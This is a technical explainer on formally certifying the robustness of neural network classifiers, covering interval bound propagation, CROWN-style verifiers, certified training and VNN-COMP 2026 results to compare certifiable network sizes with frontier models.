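# The size gap between certifiably robust neural networks and frontier AI models

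## What does it mean to certify a neural network?

Certifying a neural network means proving that its output has a stated property for every input in a stated set. The proof is called a certificate. Most of the research is on image classifiers, where the usual property is that small changes to an image do not change the predicted class. Testing cannot establish this because it covers only the inputs someone tried.

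Today's certified networks are much smaller than frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, extended certificates that hold with certainty to image classifiers of about two billion parameters, but only for very small changes to the image and for 41.2% of test images. General-purpose verifiers, programs that try to prove properties of networks other people have trained, handle far smaller networks. In the 2026 round of the field's annual contest, the largest network had 138 million parameters and most had well under ten million, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Frontier models also produce text, code and actions, whereas a classifier picks one label from a fixed list.

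### Networks and adversarial examples

A neural network is a calculation on lists of numbers, done in layers. For an image, the input list holds the brightness of every pixel in each of three colours. Each layer multiplies its input list by a table of weights, adds further numbers called biases, and passes each result through a simple non-linear function. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Each unit that computes one of a layer's output values is called a neuron. The weights and biases are the network's parameters, and training adjusts them until the outputs fit a set of examples. The last layer of a classifier produces one score per class, and the answer is the class with the highest score.

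Classifiers that do well on ordinary images fail on adversarial examples. An attacker alters a correctly classified picture so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet the network assigns it to another class. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) recount in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that researchers proposed many defences that seemed to work against existing attacks, but stronger attacks later defeated most of them. This history is the main reason for wanting proofs of robustness.

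A certificate has to cover every allowed alteration of an image with one argument, because testing them one by one is infeasible even for tiny images. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input values. If each value may stay the same or go up or down by one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255, there are 3 to the power of 3,072 variants, a number with 1,466 digits.

### Local robustness, radius and certified accuracy

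Let F(x) be the class that the network predicts for input x. The network is locally robust at x, with radius ε, if

F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

The radius is the largest distance from x that the certificate covers, and the inputs within that distance form a "ball" around x. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) restates the task as a minimisation. For each rival class, the goal is to find the smallest value, anywhere in the ball, of the correct class's score minus the rival's score. If that value is above zero for every rival, no input in the ball can change the answer.

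The bars in the formula stand for a distance, and the field mostly uses two of them:

- ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single input value, max |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|.
- ℓ2 distance is the square root of the sum of squared changes, √Σ(x′ᵢ − xᵢ)².

An ℓ∞ radius lets every pixel change by the full amount at once, while an ℓ2 radius limits the combined change across all pixels. Radii in the two distances are therefore not comparable as numbers. For input values between 0 and 1, Cohen and colleagues note that an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 steps of 1/255, ten pixels by 80 steps each, a hundred by 25 or a thousand by 8. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, and shifting each by one step produces an ℓ∞ distance of 1/255, or about 0.004, and an ℓ2 distance of about 1.52. A certificate with an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 does not cover this change, although no viewer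 would notice it.

Local robustness concerns one input, so researchers describe a whole network by its certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly and that have a certificate at a given radius. Correctness is required because a network that gave every image the same label would be perfectly robust but nearly useless. Certified accuracy falls as the radius grows. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues reported certified accuracy of 49% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 and 12% at a radius of 3.0. Accuracy on unaltered images also fell, from 67% to 44%, because they chose different settings for the larger radius. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on the true share of robust, correct answers. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound, since attacks can miss adversarial examples.

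### A worked example

A network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two classes is small enough to certify by hand:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
score of class A = h₁
score of class B = h₂ + 0.1

At the input (0.5, 0.3) the hidden values are 0.8 and 0.2, so A scores 0.8, B scores 0.3, and the network answers A with a margin of 0.5. Certifying this answer within an ℓ∞ radius of 0.2 means proving that it stays A for every input in the square where x₁ runs from 0.3 to 0.7 and x₂ from 0.1 to 0.5.

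Each ReLU is either on, passing its input through, or off, outputting zero. Once the on-off pattern is fixed, the margin between A and B is linear, and its lowest value is easy to find.

| h₁ | h₂ | When this happens | Margin of A over B | Lowest margin in the square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ ≥ x₂ | 2x₂ − 0.1 | 0.1, where x₂ = 0.1 |
| on | off | x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ ≤ x₂ | x₁ + x₂ − 0.1 | 0.5, where x₁ = x₂ = 0.3 |
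| off | on | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 and x₁ ≥ x₂ | x₂ − x₁ − 0.1 | impossible: x₁ + x₂ is at least 0.4 |
| off | off | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 and x₁ ≤ x₂ | −0.1 | impossible for the same reason |

The margin is positive in both possible cases, so the network is locally robust at this input with radius 0.2. The table also gives the exact limit on the radius. For a radius ε, x₂ can fall to 0.3 − ε and the lowest margin is 0.5 − 2ε, which reaches zero at ε = 0.25. No certificate is possible at a radius of 0.3, because the square then contains the point (0.5, 0), where A scores 0.5 and B scores 0.6.

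This procedure is a complete verifier: given enough time, it settles every query with either a proof or a counterexample. But the number of cases doubles with every neuron that could be on or off, so a hundred undecided neurons give about 10³⁰ patterns. The usual remedy is branch and bound, which also splits a query into cases but computes a quick bound for each group of cases and drops the group as soon as the bound is good enough. This helps a great deal, but the underlying problem is still hard. Verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means that a method that was fast on every query could also be used to quickly solve a large family of other hard problems. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, credit the NP-completeness result to the developers of Reluplex, an early verifier.

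An incomplete verifier is faster but may return "unknown". The simplest one computes an interval, with a lower and an upper bound, for each neuron in turn. In the square of radius 0.2, h₁ lies between 0.4 and 1.2 and h₂ between 0 and 0.6. Combining the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂ gives A a score of 0.4 and B a score of 0.7, so the method returns "unknown" even though the correct answer is yes. This combination cannot occur, because the lowest h₁ requires x₁ = 0.3 and the highest h₂ requires x₁ = 0.7. The method misses this because it bounds each neuron separately, although both depend on the same input. Vorobyov and Ilyushin use the same pair of sums to illustrate the problem. On the toy network, intervals can certify radii only up to 0.125, half the true limit.

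Another quick method uses the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can stretch the distance between two inputs. The toy network's margin has a Lipschitz constant of 2 in ℓ2 distance, so a margin of 0.5 cannot reach zero unless the input moves at least 0.5 / 2 = 0.25, which in this case is the exact limit. For an ordinary deep network, one usually knows only an upper bound on the constant. Hu and colleagues warn that the standard bound, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants, can be so loose that the certified radius becomes extremely small.

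Even complete verifiers leave some cases undecided in practice, because users set a time limit. Ladner and colleagues report results for two networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 contest, ran for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. It certified 66.04% of the images for a seven-layer network and ran out of time on 6.58%. For a wider version of the same network, it certified 60.28% and ran out of time on 14.33%. The wider network has lower certified accuracy, but it is unknown whether it is less robust. If both networks were robust on all their undecided images, the wider one would lead by 74.6% to 72.6%.

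### Training, verifying and wrapping

People use "certification" for three activities: training a network so that its properties are easy to prove, verifying an existing network, and wrapping a network in a procedure that carries its own guarantee. The four methods that produce most of the results divide among these activities as follows.

- **Interval training** is a training method: it computes interval bounds like those above at each training step and adjusts the parameters until the bounds themselves favour the right class.
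- **Linear bound propagation** is mainly a verification method: it bounds the network's output by linear functions of the input, which preserves much of the information that intervals lose, and it often serves as the quick bound inside branch and bound.
- **Lipschitz architectures** belong with training, because the design of the layers fixes a Lipschitz constant in advance and a certificate then costs no more than one ordinary prediction.
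- **Randomized smoothing** is a wrapper: it classifies many noisy copies of an input and certifies the majority answer statistically.

Many results combine these activities. The two CIFAR-10 networks above were trained with an interval-based method and then checked by a verifier built on linear bounds. Li and colleagues explain that this combination is common because, on networks with ordinary training, verifiers tend either to run for a very long time or to return bounds too weak to prove anything.

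The distinction matters for any claim about size, since a certificate for a purpose-built network proves nothing about an ordinary network with as many parameters. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) makes this point for its own family of methods. Every feed-forward network made of standard layers, except attention layers, has a Lipschitz constant, but after ordinary training its value is unknown, so it cannot be used for a certificate. With a wrapper, the guarantee does not apply to the original network, which can remain as easy to fool as before. Cohen and colleagues present smoothing, which is one such wrapper, as a way to get robust classifiers "that are not neural networks".

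### Deterministic and probabilistic certificates

A deterministic certificate is certain to hold under its assumptions, while a probabilistic certificate has a small chance of being wrong. As Li and colleagues define them, if an adversarial example exists inside the ball, a deterministic method never issues a certificate, and a probabilistic method issues one with probability at most α, which the user chooses beforehand (for instance, 0.1%). This probability comes from the method's own random sampling and is independent of the input. Of the four methods, only randomized smoothing normally gives probabilistic certificates.

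Hu and colleagues consider even an error rate below 0.1% unsuitable for security-critical uses. In practice, the contrast is less stark. Many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round, and Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a counterexample very close to a decision boundary can appear or vanish depending on the software's numerical details. Verifiers can also contain bugs. In the contest's main track of 3,373 queries, the organisers counted 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for the fourth-place tool and one for the winner.

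Some bounds called "certified" fit neither definition. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports results for GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, using bounds multiplied by a safety factor. In 450 checks against random samples and attacks (150 of them on GPT-2), the bounds had no errors at a factor of 2.0. This is decent evidence that the factor is large enough, but a certificate would need an argument that it always is.

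### Why "the largest certified network" has no single answer

The contest's 138-million-parameter network is VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 150,528 inputs. The winning verifier proved all 18 queries about it. Some queries allow changes to a single pixel and others to every pixel, and 18 queries are too few to estimate certified accuracy. Another group of networks in the contest have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs. The property to prove for them is a limit on the output over a whole square of inputs, which is not local robustness. Many of their weights are zeros added only to fit the network into a standard format.

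Parameter count is a poor guide to what a verifier can handle, and networks much smaller than VGG-16 can be harder to verify. The contest included two vision transformers, which are image classifiers built on the attention mechanism that language models use. They had 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and 3,072 inputs. At an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255, the overall winner proved 123 of 200 queries, although one lower-placed tool reported proofs for all 200. The designers had already removed the queries that a simple method could prove, so the success rates for VGG-16 and the transformers are not directly comparable.

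The size of the largest network that can be certified depends just as much on the radius and accuracy required. For the seven-layer CIFAR-10 design, raising the ℓ∞ radius from 2/255 to 8/255, with a separate network trained for each, lowers certified accuracy from 66.04% to 35.49% and ordinary accuracy from 83.54% to 57.19%. If no accuracy is required, size has no limit, because a network that gives every image the same label could have a trillion parameters and still have a valid certificate at any radius.

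How large a certified network can be also depends on the type of guarantee. Randomized smoothing makes no assumptions about the network it wraps, so the network's size is limited only by the compute needed to run it on many noisy copies of each image. Hu and colleagues estimate that each image requires thousands to tens of thousands of copies.

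## How large are the networks trained with interval bounds?

Most research on interval training uses one design, CNN-7, a seven-layer network with about 17 million parameters. Researchers have used it to certify images no larger than 64 by 64 pixels. Calculating the bounds would take little compute even for much larger networks. The obstacle to using larger networks is that the bounds widen from layer to layer, and keeping them narrow reduces the network's accuracy.

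### Passing a box through the layers

Interval bound propagation (IBP) starts from the box of all inputs within ℓ∞ distance ε of an image. For each layer it computes a new box that contains every output the layer could produce. A box has a list of centres c and a list of half-widths r. At the input, c is the image itself and every entry of r is ε. A linear layer with weights W and biases b gives

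c′ = Wc + b
r′ = |W|r

where |W| is the table of weights without its minus signs. The lower bounds are l = c′ − r′ and the upper bounds are u = c′ + r′. ReLU never falls as its input rises, so it only has to act on the two ends:

l′ = max(0, l)
u′ = max(0, u)

Convolutional layers, which slide a small set of weights (a filter) across the image, are also linear, so the same rules apply to them. After the last layer, the correct class's lowest score minus a rival class's highest score is a lower bound on the margin between them.

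An IBP pass multiplies by both W and |W|, while an ordinary pass multiplies only by W, so an IBP pass takes about twice as much computation for a network of any size. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024), a benchmark of interval-based methods, gives the same factor of two for a training step.

Interval bounds give the exact range of each neuron in a single layer. The error appears when a later layer recombines neurons that share inputs, as in the toy network of the previous section. Suppose x₁ and x₂ can each move by 0.1 either way, one layer computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the next computes y₁ + y₂ and y₁ − y₂. Large biases can keep every ReLU on, so the ReLUs don't affect the widths. The computed half-widths are 0.2 after the first layer, which is correct, and 0.4 after the second. But y₁ + y₂ equals 2x₁, which can move by only 0.2 either way, so its interval is twice as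 wide as it should be.

### Training on the worst case

In an ordinarily trained network, this error usually grows until the final bounds are too loose to prove anything. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal et al., 2018) showed that training on the bounds can prevent this. Ordinary training minimises the loss log(1 + Σ exp(−mᵢ)), where mᵢ is the margin over rival class i. IBP training replaces each margin with its interval lower bound.

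In the toy network, with a radius of 0.2, the margin is 0.5 at the input and 0.1 at the worst point of the square, while the interval bound is −0.3. The corresponding losses are 0.47, 0.64 and 0.85. The interval loss is never lower than the true worst-case loss, so reducing it far enough makes the network robust.

Training can tighten the bounds in two ways. It can push a neuron's upper bound below zero, so that the neuron always outputs zero and adds no uncertainty. It can also find weights for which the paths from an input to an output do not cancel, since intervals lose no precision when there is no cancellation. Both restrict what the network can compute, so accuracy falls. The bounds can grow very large early in training, so the usual schedule starts with a radius of zero and raises it gradually.

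Researchers who trained networks with linear bounds instead of intervals got worse results, even though linear bounds are tighter. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) explains this by citing earlier findings that tighter bounds make the loss discontinuous and harder to minimise.

Recent progress has come from using intervals less. Two methods are now standard:

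- **SABR** first runs an attack to find a damaging input, then computes intervals only for a small box around it.
- **MTL-IBP** minimises a weighted average of the interval loss and the loss on attacked images.

Neither loss is an upper bound on the worst case, so a verifier has to prove robustness after training. The weight on the interval loss can be tiny. Mao and colleagues' best MTL-IBP settings for CIFAR-10 used a weight of 0.01 at a radius of 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255.

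Even that small share greatly affects how many images the verifier can certify. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) compared two CNN-7 networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255. One was trained only on attacked images. It classified 88.23% of ordinary test images correctly and 73.26% under attack, but the verifier certified only 1.2% of the first 500. The other, trained with a method that includes intervals, scored 81.55% and 70.71%, and the verifier certified 64.4% of the same 500. Both networks have the same architecture, so size cannot explain the difference.

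### CNN-7 and its certified accuracy

CNN-7 has five convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones, in which every neuron receives every output of the previous layer. The layer list in Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, implies about 17.2 million parameters for CIFAR-10. Nearly 98% of them are in the first fully connected layer, while the convolutional layers have about 0.4 million in total. The network's size therefore depends heavily on the image's size when it reaches that fully connected layer. For TinyImageNet, a set of 64-by-64-pixel images in 200 classes, Mao and colleagues made the last convolution shrink the image further, which keeps the network at about 17 million parameters even though the input has four times as many pixels as CIFAR-10's.

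The table gives accuracy on unaltered images, then certified accuracy, both in per cent. CC-Dist and AD-CERT are newer methods that use a network trained on attacked images as a teacher. CC-Dist copies the teacher's last hidden layer, and AD-CERT copies its class probabilities. With ordinary training, CNN-7 reaches 91.27% on CIFAR-10 and 47.96% on TinyImageNet, but with negligible certified accuracy.

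| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 26.77 / 19.82 | Mao and colleagues |
| SABR | 77.86 / 63.61 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 30.58 / 20.96 | Mao and colleagues |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 / 64.41 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 35.97 / 27.73 | Mao and colleagues |
| CC-Dist | 81.59 / 64.43 | 55.18 / 35.05 | 43.86 / 27.61 | De Palma |
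| AD-CERT | 79.21 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 40.06 / 28.19 | Melis and colleagues |
| SABR, retuned | 80.15 / 64.44 | 54.93 / 34.96 | 40.61 / 28.86 | Kaulen and colleagues |
| MTL-IBP, retuned | 79.87 / 64.54 | 54.18 / 35.27 | 39.75 / 30.67 | Kaulen and colleagues |

At a radius of 8/255, the newest method's certified accuracy is only about half a percentage point above that of plain IBP. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled. The stall may reflect a limit of ReLU networks with interval training, since Melis and colleagues list a certified accuracy of 40.39% at the same radius for SortNet, a Lipschitz architecture.

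At the smaller radii, the newer methods improve on plain IBP, but their ranking is uncertain. With better settings, the older MTL-IBP certifies more TinyImageNet images than either teacher-based method. When Melis and colleagues reran CC-Dist on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 with their own teacher, it certified 59.80% of images, nearly five points below De Palma's figure. They acknowledge that more tuning might narrow the gap.

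All these figures are probably also somewhat too high, because Kaulen and colleagues chose settings based on results on the test images, which they describe as common practice. When they used separate images to choose the settings, the results were worse in almost every case.

The hardest data set in this line of work is ImageNet, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels but with all 1,000 classes. Each image has 12,288 input values, about a twelfth of the number in a 224-by-224 photograph. De Palma's CNN-7 classified 28.62% of these images correctly and was certified robust on 14.12% at a radius of 1/255. De Palma ran only CC-Dist and the method it builds on at this scale, and left out three other pairs of methods because they required too much computation.

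### Does a wider network do better?

The 2026 contest included a direct test of size. Its organisers describe six networks trained with MTL-IBP, with a CNN-7 and a Wide CNN-7 for each of three combinations of data set and radius. Kaulen and colleagues' Wide CNN-7 has twice as many filters as the CNN-7 in every convolutional layer. If the contest used the same design, its wide CIFAR-10 networks have about 35.2 million parameters each.

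The table below uses Ladner and colleagues' figures, given as percentages of 10,000 test images. The last column is the percentage correctly classified minus the percentages certified and timed out. If every timeout was on a correctly classified image, this should be the percentage for which the verifier found an adversarial example.

| Data set and radius | Network | Correct | Certified | Timed out | Refuted |
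|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54 | 66.04 | 6.58 | 10.92 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37 | 60.28 | 14.33 | 10.76 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19 | 35.49 | 1.34 | 20.36 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74 | 34.60 | 1.32 | 21.82 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21 | 27.81 | 2.36 | 11.04 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89 | 28.35 | 4.01 | 9.53 |

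For the CIFAR-10 pair at 2/255 from the previous section, the verifier refuted almost the same share of images on both networks. The wide network's certified accuracy is 5.76 points lower because its timeout rate is 7.75 points higher. If the same fraction of undecided images is robust for both networks, the wide one has higher robust accuracy once that fraction exceeds about 74%. Nobody knows the fraction, but the measured loss is at least partly due to the 1,000-second limit.

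The time limit explains much less at 8/255, where timeouts are rare and about equally common for both networks. The verifier found adversarial examples for 1.46 percentage points more of the images on the wide network. On TinyImageNet, the wide network is slightly better on both accuracy measures despite more timeouts. Both differences in certified accuracy are under one point. Kaulen and colleagues saw standard deviations of up to 0.5 points between training runs that differed only in random seed, so neither result is strong evidence about width.

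The number of undecided neurons, meaning those that can be either on or off within the ball, may explain why width adds so many timeouts at 2/255 and none at 8/255. CNN-7 has about 230,000 ReLU neurons on CIFAR-10. For networks trained at 2/255, Mao and colleagues estimate that 1.0% to 1.3% of neurons are undecided after plain IBP training, and 1.5% to 3.4% after MTL-IBP training. A verifier may therefore have to split on roughly 3,500 to 7,900 neurons in an MTL-IBP network. Doubling the width would double that number if the share stayed the same. At 8/255, the much heavier interval loss probably leaves few undecided neurons at either width.

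A lower weight on the interval loss could also explain the result at 2/255, since it too tends to raise ordinary accuracy, reduce the number of certificates and cause more timeouts. The contest has only one network of each width per setting, so its results cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of this weight. Kaulen and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing many settings for each architecture. In a preliminary experiment on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the wide design did very well overall, but for SABR the standard CNN-7 produced more than half of the best trade-offs, especially those with high certified accuracy. They warn that the 300-second limit in this experiment may have favoured smaller networks.

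A longer time limit would require a lot of computation. In Mao and colleagues' benchmark, training the MTL-IBP network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 took about 10 hours on one graphics processor, and certifying its test images took about 75 hours.

### Why depth is harder than width

The intervals in the earlier example become looser as layers are added. After ten layers of the same pair of sums, inputs that can move by 0.1 produce outputs that can move by 3.2, but the intervals allow 102.4, which is 32 times too much. Mao and colleagues likewise describe the error of IBP as growing exponentially with depth.

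Adding width loosens interval bounds less than adding depth, as a rough calculation shows. In a chain of linear layers with random weights, a layer of n neurons has n paths from each of its inputs to each output of the next layer. The contributions of these paths partly cancel, so their sum grows like √n, but interval bounds add their absolute values and grow like n. Each additional layer therefore multiplies the ratio of the interval bound to the true range by about 0.8√n, which is 8 for a layer of 100 neurons. Doubling the width to 200 raises this factor only to about 11.

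Trained networks show a similar pattern. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) tests networks from half to 16 times the width of CNN-7 and concludes that added width requires less extra constraint on the weights during training than added depth does. If widening changed only the number of filters, the widest network would have roughly 370 million parameters on CIFAR-10, far more than the CNN-7 versions in the tables above. But the experiment measures certified accuracy on training images, so it does not show what certified accuracy such a network would reach on new images.

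Interval analysis has some limits that apply to networks of any size. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, proved that for any network that classifies three points, there is a valid specification over those points that interval analysis cannot prove. Their result for networks with one hidden layer is stronger. For any radius α below 1, there is a set of points, each 2 apart, that no one-hidden-layer network can classify with interval proofs of robustness at that radius. The balls around these points do not overlap, so a robust classifier is possible in principle. The number of points needed grows no faster than 1/α.

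These theorems do not predict how many real images can be certified, and they apply only to proofs that use intervals alone. Other proof methods can certify more images on the same network. Kaulen and colleagues cite an MTL-IBP network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 on which linear bounds certified 51.35% of test images and branch and bound certified 63.24%.

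## How large a network can linear bound propagation verify?

In the 2026 contest, tools based on linear bound propagation proved properties of VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters. Vorobyov and Ilyushin computed bounds for a network with about 1.07 billion weights, but they measured memory use and did not report proving any properties. Memory is the main limit on the method. Memory use depends less on the number of parameters than on how many neurons the network has, how many quantities the verifier bounds and how many cases it handles at once.

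### How CROWN bounds a network

CROWN, published in 2018, is the standard form of linear bound propagation. It replaces each ReLU with straight lines, because a chain of linear functions is linear and its lowest value over a ball is easy to find.

Suppose the input z of a ReLU neuron lies between l and u. If l is at least zero, the neuron is always on, and if u is at most zero, it is always off, so it is already linear. If l is negative and u is positive, the neuron is undecided (researchers also say "unstable"), and CROWN encloses it between two lines:

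λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l), with λ between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The error is largest at z = 0, where the line lies −ul / (u − l) above the true output. For a range from −r to r, this maximum error is r/2, so a wider range gives a worse approximation.

CROWN then works backwards from the output to the input. In the toy network from the first section, the margin of class A over class B is h₁ − h₂ − 0.1. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.2, the calculation goes as follows:

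1. The first neuron is always on, so h₁ = x₁ + x₂. The second neuron's input, x₁ − x₂, runs from −0.2 to 0.6, so this neuron is undecided and its upper line is 0.75(x₁ − x₂) + 0.15.
2. The margin subtracts h₂, so a lower bound on the margin needs the upper line for h₂. (A neuron with a positive coefficient would need its lower line.)
3. Substituting both expressions gives a margin of at least 0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ − 0.25.
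4. The lowest value of this function in the square is 0, where x₁ = 0.3 and x₂ = 0.1.

At a radius of 0.2, the true lowest margin is 0.1 and the interval bound is −0.3. CROWN just fails at this radius but certifies every smaller one. Interval bounds stop certifying at 0.125, and the true limit is 0.25. CROWN does better than intervals because the two occurrences of x₁ partly cancel before it takes the minimum.

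The same steps work for a network of any depth. The verifier starts with a row of coefficients for the output, multiplies it by the slopes of the lines and then by the weights of the layer below, and repeats until it has coefficients a for the input values and a constant b. Over an ℓ∞ ball around x₀, the lowest value of the resulting function is

a·x₀ + b − ε(|a₁| + |a₂| + …).

For an ℓ2 ball, the sum in brackets becomes √(a₁² + a₂² + …).

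The lines depend on l and u, so CROWN needs a range for every hidden neuron before it can bound the output. In the first layer, intervals give these ranges exactly. For each neuron in the second layer, CROWN treats the neuron as an output and runs a backward pass from it to the input, then repeats this for each later layer. A verifier can save work by computing intervals first and skipping the backward pass for neurons whose intervals show that they are always on or always off. It can also use intervals alone for all the hidden neurons, but then the ranges are wider, the lines fit less well and the errors build up from layer to layer.

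### Optimised slopes and split cases

The lower line is valid for any slope λ from 0 to 1, and the best choice depends on the rest of the network. For example, for ReLU(z) − z/2 with z between −1 and 1, a slope of 0 or 1 gives a lower bound of −0.5, while a slope of 0.5 gives 0, the true minimum. α-CROWN makes each such slope an adjustable parameter, α, and improves it by gradient ascent, much as training adjusts weights. Every intermediate setting gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop at any time.

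Even the best slopes leave some error, so α-CROWN may still return "unknown". Branch and bound then splits the query into two cases, with an undecided neuron either on or off. In the toy network at radius 0.2, one split on the second neuron is enough, because it leaves the two possible cases in the first section's table. The lowest margin is 0.1 when that neuron is on, and when it is off the margin is x₁ + x₂ − 0.1, which is at least 0.3 everywhere in the square.

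The figure of 0.3 was computed without using the fact that the second neuron is off only when x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0. β-CROWN includes such constraints in the bound by adding a term, here β(x₁ − x₂) with β ≥ 0, to the margin. This term is never positive in this case, so the sum is still a valid lower bound. With β = 1, the sum becomes 2x₁ − 0.1, which is at least 0.5, the exact minimum for this case. Verifiers could also get this answer by solving a linear program for each case, but that is slow. β-CROWN needs only the matrix multiplications of an ordinary backward pass, so a graphics processor (GPU) can bound thousands of cases together while adjusting all their α and β values.

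The verifier α,β-CROWN combines these methods. It also adds cutting planes, which are extra constraints derived from cases it has already examined, and can use an exact optimisation program for smaller networks. MathWorks, which offers a MATLAB interface to the verifier, describes β-CROWN as complete for networks whose only non-linear parts are piecewise linear, such as ReLU, but warns that it can significantly increase memory use and runtime.

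### Where the memory goes

VGG-16's weights take up about 0.55 GB at four bytes each. The coefficients of the backward pass can take far more memory, because their matrix has one row for each quantity the verifier bounds and one column for each neuron in the layer it has reached.

The first two convolutional layers of VGG-16 each have 64 × 224 × 224 neurons, or about 3.2 million. A full matrix linking every neuron in one to every neuron in the other would have about 10 trillion entries and take up 41 TB, about 1,700 times the memory of a 24 GB GPU.

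Verifiers do not need to store this matrix, because almost all of its entries are zero. The second layer's filters contain only 36,864 weights, and a backward pass can apply them as a convolution run in reverse. Each second-layer neuron depends on a patch of 3 by 3 positions in the first layer's 64 channels, so it needs only 576 coefficients. Storing these for the whole layer takes 7.4 GB. After one more step back, each neuron depends on 75 input values (5 by 5 positions in three colours), and the total falls to about 1 GB. Ladner and colleagues report that the developers of nnenum, another verifier in the contest, reduced its memory use this year by improving how it handles sparse operations such as convolutions.

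Sparsity helps less in deeper layers, where each neuron depends on a large part of the image. The last convolutional layer has about 100,000 neurons, and a full set of coefficients linking them to the 150,528 inputs would take 60 GB. The rows are independent, so a verifier can process them in batches, which saves memory but takes longer. The final margins need less memory because there are only 999 of them. Their coefficients over the 3.2 million neurons of the first layer take 12.8 GB if the verifier computes them all together, or 13 MB if it computes one margin at a time.

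Optimising the slopes takes more memory, because each undecided neuron has a separate α for each quantity the verifier bounds and each case it has in memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured memory use for a six-layer handwritten-digit classifier from an earlier contest, whose weights take up about 1.5 MB. Branch and bound used 212 MB with 512 cases in memory at once and 1,537 MB with 4,096 cases. Each extra case therefore took about 0.37 MB, a quarter of the size of the network's weights.

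### Network sizes in the 2026 contest

The table lists some of the contest's networks, with the sizes reported by Ladner and colleagues and the results of α,β-CROWN, the winner. The inputs are the values that can vary in a query. "Refuted" means the verifier found a counterexample, and the remaining queries stayed undecided.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Queries | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
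| VGG-16 (photographs) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| cGAN (image generation) | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 21 | 8 | 12 |
| TLLVerifyBench (lattice networks) | 0.02–67 million | 2 | 32 | 20 | 12 |
| NN4Sys (databases and video streaming) | 0.03–37 million | 1–308 | 194 | 194 | 0 |
| MetaRoom (indoor objects) | 0.5–7.4 million | 5,376 | 100 | 93 | 6 |
| TinyImageNet ResNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 139 | 38 |
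| CIFAR-100 ResNets | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 |
| Collins Aerospace | 1.8 million | 1.2 million | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 |

Apart from VGG-16, every network in the table with more than ten million parameters has at most 308 inputs. When only a few inputs can vary, a verifier can split their ranges into smaller boxes, which is usually impractical for an image. The CNN-7 networks from the previous section take whole images and are larger than most of the others. The contest included 60 queries about these networks and their wide versions, and deliberately favoured hard ones. The winner proved 27 and refuted 11.

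A large input doesn't prevent an attack from finding a counterexample, because the attack only has to run the network. The Collins Aerospace network has eight times as many inputs as VGG-16, but the tools refuted all six of its queries, so these results don't show that anyone can certify a network at that resolution. No tool proved any query about the traffic-sign networks, even though the largest of them has only about one-eightieth as many parameters as VGG-16.

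#### VGG-16

The running times are the best clue to the difficulty of the 18 VGG-16 queries, because Ladner and colleagues do not say how many pixels each query changes, or by how much. α,β-CROWN proved the first 15 queries in 9 to 26 seconds each. The last three took between 1,051 and 1,103 seconds each. The tools in third and fourth place proved only the first 15, and the second-placed tool proved those and one of the last three.

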